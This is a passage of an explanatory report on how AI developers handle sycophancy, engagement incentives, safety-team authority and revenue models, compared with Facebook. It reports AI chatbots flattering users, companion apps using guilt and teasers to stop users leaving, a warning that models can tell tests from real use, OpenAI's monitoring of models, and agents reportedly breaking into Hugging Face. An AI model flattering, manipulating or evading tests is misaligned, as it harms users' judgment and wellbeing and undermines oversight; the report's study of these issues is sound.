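The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

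The finished update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Their comments mostly concerned tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's launch process had no test for it.

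OpenAI trusted favorable metrics over the unease of a few experts. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release, which helps explain why a vague complaint had little influence. OpenAI later said the decision was wrong.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

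This happened in the same month that the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's shortened safety tests, but more time would not necessarily have helped. Another month of the same tests would still not have checked for sycophancy, and might have recorded more approval from users. The failure came from what OpenAI measured and from its decision to trust those measurements over its testers.

OpenAI's account doesn't show that it wanted people to spend more time in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up is a sign of satisfaction, much as a comment on Facebook was supposed to be a sign of meaningful interaction. The two companies made a similar mistake in choosing what to reward, but OpenAI withdrew its update within days, while Zuckerberg rejected a broad fix two years after the News Feed change.

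OpenAI's decision was also easier because the flattery was obvious and the earlier model was ready to use. Milder flattery that people enjoyed without noticing might have passed every test and remained in the product. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this is less reassuring because a person can be satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees.

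### Experiments on agreeable chatbots

Sycophancy was common across models, not limited to one bad update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

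In one of their experiments, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who had used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or try to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In related experiments with imagined conflicts, neither a colder tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply made a significant difference to their judgments. To reduce these effects, a developer would have to change the content of a model's replies, because a less friendly style or a warning label would probably do little.

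These experiments measured what people intended to do shortly after one conversation, not whether they later apologized. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied longer use in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks.

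Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it appeared even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Commercial products with memory might have a larger effect, though the trial can't show that.

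Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging version tended to cite its objective advice. A company that simply follows users' choices would make its chatbot more agreeable, even if those users later enjoyed being with other people a little less.

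In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is in some tension with the drop in willingness to make amends that Cheng and colleagues found. The results may both be correct, since a person can feel more justified without thinking worse of anyone else. But the harm to relationships is less settled than the preference for flattery.

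### Heavy use and loneliness

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues), a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

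People randomly assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than the 4.35 minutes for those assigned to type. Because assignment was random, this is direct evidence that a more expressive design can raise use. At the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were also less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. However, that comparison leaves out any effect of the extra minutes the voice produced, and the voice's advantages faded with longer daily use.

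People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the trial, spent less time socializing and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.32 minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

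*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, without anyone reading them. Most users in the sample used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users could therefore look healthy even if a product harmed its most attached users.

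Studies of chatbots meant for companionship give mixed results:

- In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session for a week, and significantly less lonely than a comparison group on four of the seven days.
- In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with playing word games. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks.
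- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year, and linked sustained companionship use to lower well-being through less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and nobody assigned them to use the app, so the link may not be causal.

The shorter studies may miss effects that take time to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. In a month-long study, this affected how often people said goodbye to the chatbot, which the researchers treated as a sign of attachment. The effect did not appear after a single session, so a company that relied on brief A/B tests could miss such an effect.

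### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A company can also tell from a goodbye that a user is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond. They had another AI model play the user and chat briefly with each of six popular apps, then sent a farewell. They collected 200 responses per app and counted those that tried to stop the user from leaving, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

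| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legally stated public purpose, shows that a companion app can let people leave politely. Unlike the others, it sold no premium extras at the time.

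De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 people said goodbye to a chatbot and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. Those who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Every other tactic also kept people longer than the plain farewell did.

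People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave. The extra minutes would have looked like success in engagement data, even though most of these people were trying to leave. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, so the tactics may not work in the long run.

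The behavior found in the study comes close to meeting the definition of engagement-driven design, but the study doesn't show why the apps behaved that way. A company may have instructed its characters to cling to users, or a model may have learned to do this from fiction and role-play. Most of these apps are also made by companies that aren't racing to build frontier models. Their behavior is a warning about what the companionship business rewards, but it is weaker evidence about the companies that make general assistants.

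### Meta's rules, Grok and the lawsuits over minors

Some frontier developers have entered that business too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. The rules do not show that Meta allowed these conversations in order to increase use. In the same year, xAI added an animated companion to Grok, and press reports described an affection score that unlocked more sexual content as it rose. If those reports are accurate, the feature directly rewarded people for continuing to talk.

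Families have sued several companies over harm to minors. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her teenage son's suicide, alleging that the app had drawn him into a dependent relationship. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, finding that they could succeed if she proved her allegations. The company later agreed to settle, which does not establish what caused his death.

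The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and rushed the testing of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility. The allegations link a competitor's launch, shortened testing and engagement-driven design to a death, which matches the pattern of platform growth races. Each link needs its own proof, and a court could find that ChatGPT gave a distressed teenager dangerous replies without finding that OpenAI had designed it to hold his attention.

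### What the developers reply

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. It also reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in its own tests. These steps are evidence against the claim that ChatGPT is designed for engagement, especially the change to the model, because a less flattering chatbot risks losing users who liked the flattery. If some of the backlash against GPT-5 came from people who missed the older model's warmth, the improvement hurt OpenAI commercially.

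But OpenAI has also boasted of how much more time people spend in ChatGPT than in rival apps. This shows that the company knows the figure and thinks investors or customers will care about it, though not that it designs ChatGPT to increase it. ChatGPT now also carries advertisements, which give OpenAI a new reason to want people to spend time there. Break reminders are easy to add but may have little effect, since anyone can dismiss one and keep typing.

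### The records that would settle the question

The most useful evidence, which developers have and outsiders lack, would be launch records for changes that affected engagement and users' welfare in opposite directions. If OpenAI had repeatedly shipped changes that served people better but reduced use, its statement about time spent would be convincing. If it had dropped such changes because use fell, it would be repeating Zuckerberg's 2020 decision. It would also help to know how much weight OpenAI gives each of its reward signals, particularly any based on how long people stay or how soon they return.

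A developer could test how a model's agreeableness affects users by giving a random group a less agreeable version for six months, comparing their use and well-being with everyone else's, and asking them at the end which version they would keep. Phang and colleagues have already shown that OpenAI can combine surveys with usage records while protecting people's privacy. The developer would need to analyze heavy users separately, since an average can hide effects on a small, attached group.

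Facebook's equivalent records became public only after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed them to American securities regulators and Congress in 2021, more than three years after the ranking change.

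## Who can stop a launch: safety teams at platforms and AI developers

Stepanov could propose a wider fix for false content on Facebook, but Zuckerberg decided whether to launch it. She led a safety team, whose job is to find and reduce a product's harms. Platforms usually call this work "integrity" or "trust and safety."

Companies like to describe their safety teams by headcount or budget, and neither figure shows whether a team can prevent anything. A team may also have the right to give advice before a launch, or a veto, which is the power to hold the launch back. A company can double its safety staff without giving anyone a veto, and one person with a veto may prevent more harm than a thousand people who handle complaints afterwards. Four questions help to show how much power a team has:

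- Can it stop a launch, or only advise against one?
- What evidence would be enough to stop a launch?
- Who can overrule the team?
- Does anyone outside the company learn of its objections?

Without an agreed standard of evidence, even a safety team with a veto has to win an argument against colleagues who are close to a deadline. If the team's objections stay secret, the company can overrule it with little consequence. Google's reviewers were in an especially weak position with Bard because they could only advise, and a manager could remove their advice.

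### Facebook's integrity staff

In September 2021 Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016. About 15,000 of them reviewed content and had no say in product design. Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the civic integrity team, took thousands of pages of internal documents when she left that year. In them, employees repeatedly identify a harm and propose a remedy, then meet resistance from people with other priorities.

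According to the New York Times, the documents also showed that 87% of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation in 2020 went to the United States, although North America had only about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked elsewhere.

An earlier leak shows more clearly who could overrule the integrity staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2020 that engineers had proposed reducing the influence of a small number of hyperactive users on what spread across Facebook. Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, objected that the change might hurt harmless enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop. Zuckerberg heard both sides and approved the change at a fifth of its proposed strength. According to the Journal, he asked the team not to bring him something like that again.

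Kaplan's objection was reasonable to raise. But his department also handled Facebook's relations with governments, so he had an interest in avoiding changes that might anger politicians.

Facebook also demanded more evidence for safeguards than for growth. Stepanov's team had to show that its fix would reduce engagement only slightly, but Facebook doesn't seem to have required anyone to show that the 2018 ranking change was harmless before it went out.

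Outsiders learned little of this until employees leaked it, and Facebook gave a misleading account even to its Oversight Board, the body it chose to review its content decisions. The Journal reported from Haugen's documents that Facebook's cross-check system gave prominent users extra protection from normal enforcement and covered 5.8 million people in 2020. In June 2021 Facebook told the board that it used the system for only a small number of decisions. It defended cross-check as a second look that prevented mistakes.

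### The end of the civic integrity team

In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team and moved the members to other groups. Haugen later said this was when she lost trust that the company was willing to invest in keeping the platform from being dangerous. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, denied that the company had disbanded the team. He said the team had joined a larger one so that methods developed for elections could also help with subjects such as health.

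Both could be describing the same event accurately. Specialists may achieve more in a large group with plenty of engineers, but a team can lose influence without anyone losing a job. Facebook no longer had a leader with a single responsibility who could take an objection about elections to the top of the company. It could have settled the dispute by publishing how many of these employees' proposals it adopted before and after the move.

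### Béjar and the choice of targets

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety tools until 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023, he argued that the company was wrong to use prevalence, the share of all views that went to content breaking its rules, as its main target. His team had instead asked users what had happened to them. In a 2021 survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days.

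Many people can encounter a harm even when its prevalence, the share of views that show it, is low. Suppose one view in 2,000 shows bullying, a prevalence of 0.05%, and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. If the bullying is spread randomly, the teenager has a 39% chance of seeing some that week. In reality it clusters around certain people, so fewer teenagers would see it, but some would see much more. Prevalence also excludes cruel messages that don't technically break a rule.

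Meta replied that prevalence and user surveys measure different things and that it uses both. That is true, but a company can collect both measures and still judge its staff by only one. If a manager's review and pay depend on prevalence, work that reduces unwanted messages without changing prevalence does little for their career. Google used the same kind of incentive in 2011, when it tied everyone's bonus to its social products. Béjar wanted Meta to set goals for what teenagers experienced, which would have given safety staff a number to cite against the engagement figures.

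### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Because this amount was fixed, it would be 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold.

People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that it never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Superalignment did long-term research and did not approve releases, so its case is more relevant to safety budgets, which executives can announce and then not deliver, than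 to vetoes over launches.

Altman has since told the New Yorker that so many safety researchers left because his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. That difference in outlook may explain the resignations, but not why the team went without the chips OpenAI had promised.

### Who decides at OpenAI

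OpenAI's formal rules give safety staff a clearer route to stopping a launch than Facebook's safety staff had. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the company's leaders can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions and can halt a release. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

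The advisory group can therefore only advise, while the committee can veto a launch. It is uncertain how freely the committee would use its veto, because OpenAI's board has already lost one fight with its chief executive. In November 2023 the board fired Altman after Sutskever, then a member, had collected about seventy pages of internal messages about Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the New Yorker's account that Altman set up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his home. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Delaying a product is a much smaller step than firing a founder and might not cause a similar revolt, but committee members may still hesitate because they know how the last confrontation ended.

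The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions rule out silently copying a careless competitor. But OpenAI may struggle to find out what a competitor has done. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wrote in an essay of November 30, 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. An executive who wants to launch could claim that a rival's standards are weak, and the safety staff would have no access to the evidence they needed to dispute it.

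### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called this streamlining before its planned sale of shares to the public.

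A spokesperson then told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Rosen had answered critics of Facebook's reorganization similarly. Constantin points out that nobody appears to have lost a job and that both sides agree on who is responsible for what. Her original article objected that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain's position partly answers that objection, because at least one person still has the whole picture.

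Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, and OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had both recently left, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Heidecke had defended the company's shorter tests in 2025. Neither departure proves that OpenAI ignored safety advice, but frequent changes of leadership weaken a safety team because each new head has to build the standing to tell a chief executive to wait.

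### Anthropic's officer and its pledge to pause

Anthropic puts a responsible scaling officer in charge of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version it adopted in 2024, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic chose Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, for the role. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore someone so senior, but he also helped direct the research that produced the models he had to judge.

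The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards. A new version, in effect from February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Kaplan defended the change by saying it made little sense for one company to promise to stop while others pressed ahead.

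His reasoning is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. It is also direct evidence of how competition affects a safety rule. Before February, someone at Anthropic who wanted a pause could point to the company's written promise, but afterward they also had to argue about how far ahead Anthropic was.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that if the company ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but the promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so no officer could invoke it against them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, can elect a majority of the board and could in theory replace those leaders, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch.

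### The reports about xAI

A former xAI employee told The Verge that the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. Another said that engineers pushed changes to users immediately and that for a long time no person reviewed them. Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, adds that the organization chart Elon Musk published in February 2026 did not mention a safety team. Many release decisions took place in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company.

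Both sources were anonymous, had left xAI and were disappointed with its products, so they may have exaggerated, but the chart provides some independent support for their account. Companies have separate reviewers because an engineer with a feature to finish is badly placed to judge whether it should wait. That remains true even if, as a defender of xAI could argue, all engineers should be responsible for safety.

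xAI had published a risk management framework in August 2025. If the former employees are right, a company can have written thresholds and hardly anyone to apply them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. That number shows how common the documents have become, but not how many people enforce them.

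### Staff and computing power moved to safety in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they moved substantial resources into safety work during 2026. All of the figures come from the companies themselves.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff by the end of November and was reassigning more than 100 others (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They went to work on alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards.

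Taking people from those teams is a more convincing sign of priorities than hiring new safety staff, because it slows the work that earns money. The second group included several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads. But the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked on safety before, or how long the transfers will last. Security work also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so some of these employees may be serving a commercial purpose as well as a public one.

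Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI also said new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That percentage applies only to monitored inference, the computing a model uses to produce its output, and it varies a lot with the type of work. The figure sounds like OpenAI's old promise to the Superalignment team, but Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it does not mean OpenAI devotes 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to safety.

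Suppose a company uses 50 units of computing power for inference that it has to monitor and 50 for everything else. Monitoring adds 10 units, which is about 9% of the new total of 110. If only 10 of the original 100 units needed monitoring, it would add 2 units, or about 2% of the total.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that need little computing power and examine a model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents. Xataka reports that the company requires this monitoring when it uses trial and error to train models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and when it tests them with tools. The monitoring could give safety staff better evidence sooner, but neither it nor Anthropic's transfers give them the power to veto a launch.

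### A comparison of four companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares public documents and press reports on the ethics structures at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to assess whether these structures could influence or delay a launch. Frimpong concluded that at all four companies, despite visible safety work, they were mostly advisory and lost influence as competition grew. He calls this "ethics suppression", in which the staff and their principles may be sincere but other people make the decisions. He distinguishes it from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show.

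The distinction is useful and fits Facebook well, but the evidence that competition is the cause is much weaker. Frimpong deliberately chose four companies with documented controversies and strong competitive pressure. A company whose ethics staff quietly stopped a bad product would probably not have qualified, and he included no company under little pressure for comparison. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted it as part of the pattern. He acknowledges that one person did all the coding, using public sources. His cases did not include Anthropic or xAI.

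### Whether written thresholds add authority

Written thresholds give AI safety staff leverage that Facebook's safety staff lacked. A developer sets the thresholds before it knows how a particular model will perform, and publishes them. If a model crosses one, the people who want to launch it have to show that the safeguards are adequate, whereas at Facebook the people proposing a safeguard had to justify it. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also tell the chief executive that a launch would break the company's published commitments, which is a stronger argument than unease about a product.

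This advantage covers only a few dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. No threshold covered sycophancy, so the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update could only advise, much like Facebook's integrity staff. AI safety staff still rely mostly on persuasion to address emotional dependence, bad advice and other everyday harms.

Thresholds also depend on tests that can detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If a model seems to fall below the threshold, a worried employee has no rule to invoke. The threshold may even help executives who want to launch, since they can answer remaining doubts by pointing out that the model passed.

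Critics reply that the executives bound by the thresholds can also rewrite them. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and OpenAI gave itself permission to do so in 2025. This is a serious objection, because a company is most tempted to relax a rule when a rival is close behind, which is when safety staff most need it. Changing a published rule is still harder than overruling a colleague in a meeting. Zuckerberg could reject Stepanov's proposal in 2020 without telling anyone outside Facebook, but journalists and employees notice when a published rule changes, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and explain any material changes.

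California's requirement has a gap, because regulators can enforce only the document a company writes for the law, even if it differs from the company's other safety policy. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the state's law and kept its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as proof that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". But a company may also write two documents because it wants to promise more than the law requires.

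On balance, written thresholds give AI safety staff more influence over the dangers those thresholds cover than Facebook's integrity staff had, but not a veto. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned shows that internal tests can change a launch, though it doesn't show that the testers had the power to require the change. Thresholds would be stronger if companies could relax them only for models whose testing had not yet begun, so that nobody could adjust the standard to fit a result.

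Outside evaluators could also make it harder to overrule safety staff in secret. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its work from within. Apollo will have six people there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

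The agreement limits what outsiders would learn about an internal dispute. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement and the choice of groups but says the access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

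None of the four evaluators can stop a launch. Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside its developer. Executives could lobby against such a law but could not change it the week before a launch.

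## Computing costs, subscriptions and advertising

The people who decide on a launch also have to fund the product, and how a company earns money affects what it wants from its users. Facebook sold advertising, so it earned more when people stayed longer, and another hour of scrolling cost it very little. A chatbot has to compute every answer separately on expensive chips, so AI developers seem to have less reason than social networks to keep people hooked, which might make their products safer. The companies' accounts partly support the claim about incentives, but give much less support to the claim about safety.

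### What Facebook and Anthropic spend

In 2011, the last full year before it went public, Facebook had about $3.7 billion in revenue and ended the year with 845 million monthly users. Its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running its data centers and delivering its service, was about $0.86 billion. That was 23% of its revenue, or roughly a dollar per user for the year.

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its share sale. In the first half of that year, it had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of that revenue, on computing and infrastructure. But this spending includes training new models, research and staff use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) separates the cost of serving customers, which is closer to what Facebook reported.

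| | Facebook, 2011 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $0.86 billion (23%) | $2.38 billion (15%) |
| All computing and infrastructure | not comparable | $8.95 billion (55%) |

Anthropic therefore spent a smaller share of its revenue on serving customers than Facebook did. However, Anthropic's figure leaves out people who use Claude for free, while Facebook's covers everyone who used the site. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost Anthropic at most $640 million. Including that amount would raise Anthropic's share to about 19%, still below Facebook's.

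An answer from Claude still costs more to provide than a page on Facebook, but Anthropic's customers pay far more than Facebook's advertisers paid for each user's attention. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that about 250 organizations spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic. The cost of serving customers has also fallen very quickly as a share of Anthropic's revenue. It was 88% in the first half of 2025, which gave the company a much stronger reason to discourage use than it had a year later.

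### Three ways to charge for an answer

What matters for a company's treatment of its users is marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more user or one more request. Suppose each answer costs a chatbot company 1 cent. A light user asks for 100 answers a month, which cost the company $1, and a heavy user asks for 3,000, which cost $30. The company could charge in one of three ways:

- a flat subscription of $20 a month
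- 3 cents for each answer
- nothing, with an advertisement on every fifth answer.

The table shows the company's monthly profit or loss on each person, with two possible prices for an advertisement. All the prices are invented.

| How the company earns money | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $19.00 profit | $10.00 loss |
| Payment by use | $2.00 profit | $60.00 profit |
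| Advertisements at 8 cents each | $0.60 profit | $18.00 profit |
| Advertisements at 4 cents each | $0.20 loss | $6.00 loss |

Under the subscription, every extra answer costs the company money, so its most profitable subscribers are those who rarely log in. But people who rarely use a product tend to cancel, and the company also wants them to come back often enough to renew. It could serve the light user another 1,900 answers a month to keep her from leaving and still break even. A subscription therefore weakens the company's motive to increase use without removing it.

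Charging by use reverses the incentive, since the heavy user brings in 30 times as much profit as the light one. With advertising, the incentive depends on whether an advertisement earns more than the cost of the answers it funds. In this example, the company breaks even at 5 cents per advertisement. If advertisements earn more than that, the company wants more use, as Facebook did, but if they earn less, it has reason to limit free use.

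Usage-based payment accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to remain the source of most of its revenue, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports. So for most of Anthropic's business, computing costs don't discourage the company from seeking more use.

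Customers can use an AI model more without spending more of their own time on it. Anthropic mostly charges for tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes, and a software agent can use millions of them while its user is away. Because customers pay for this use, a company whose costs double without better results will look for a cheaper model, whereas Facebook didn't charge its users for the time they spent on it. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which it would have little reason to advertise if customers didn't watch their spending. Charging by use mainly encourages a developer to get customers to give its models more work. That could be risky if the models make mistakes that nobody checks, but it is a different risk from a product that people find hard to stop using.

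Subscriptions may also become less common. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes predicts that Anthropic will drop them because agents take more steps per request and so cost more to run. If he is right, the company will give up the only pricing arrangement under which heavy use clearly hurts its profits.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, around the time Hitzig resigned over them. They help pay for the free version, and by the end of August OpenAI was selling them in more than 40 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that the company always labels advertisements and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, which they do not influence. It also states that advertisers can't see people's private conversations and that users can control how OpenAI personalizes the advertisements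 they see. The system picks an advertisement to suit the current conversation and, in some countries and with some settings, also uses other information from the person's use of ChatGPT.

These limits protect the answers and people's privacy, but do not address how much people use ChatGPT. OpenAI promised in August 2025 not to judge success by time spent. That promise is somewhat easier to keep because advertisers in most campaigns now pay for clicks or bid for results such as a sale. A short conversation about laptops may therefore earn OpenAI a lot, while a long one about loneliness may earn nothing. This gives OpenAI an incentive to turn more conversations toward shopping. OpenAI also says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep advertising separate from answers.

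In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so OpenAI was earning about $83 million a month from advertising. With a billion weekly users, that comes to about a dollar per user a year, whereas Facebook earned about $4.40 per monthly user in 2011. At 1 cent per answer, a dollar would pay for about two answers a week. Revenue per person who sees advertisements is higher, because the billion users include paying subscribers and people in countries where OpenAI wasn't yet selling advertisements. Even so, advertising probably covered only part of the cost of free use, unless an answer costs OpenAI much less than a cent.

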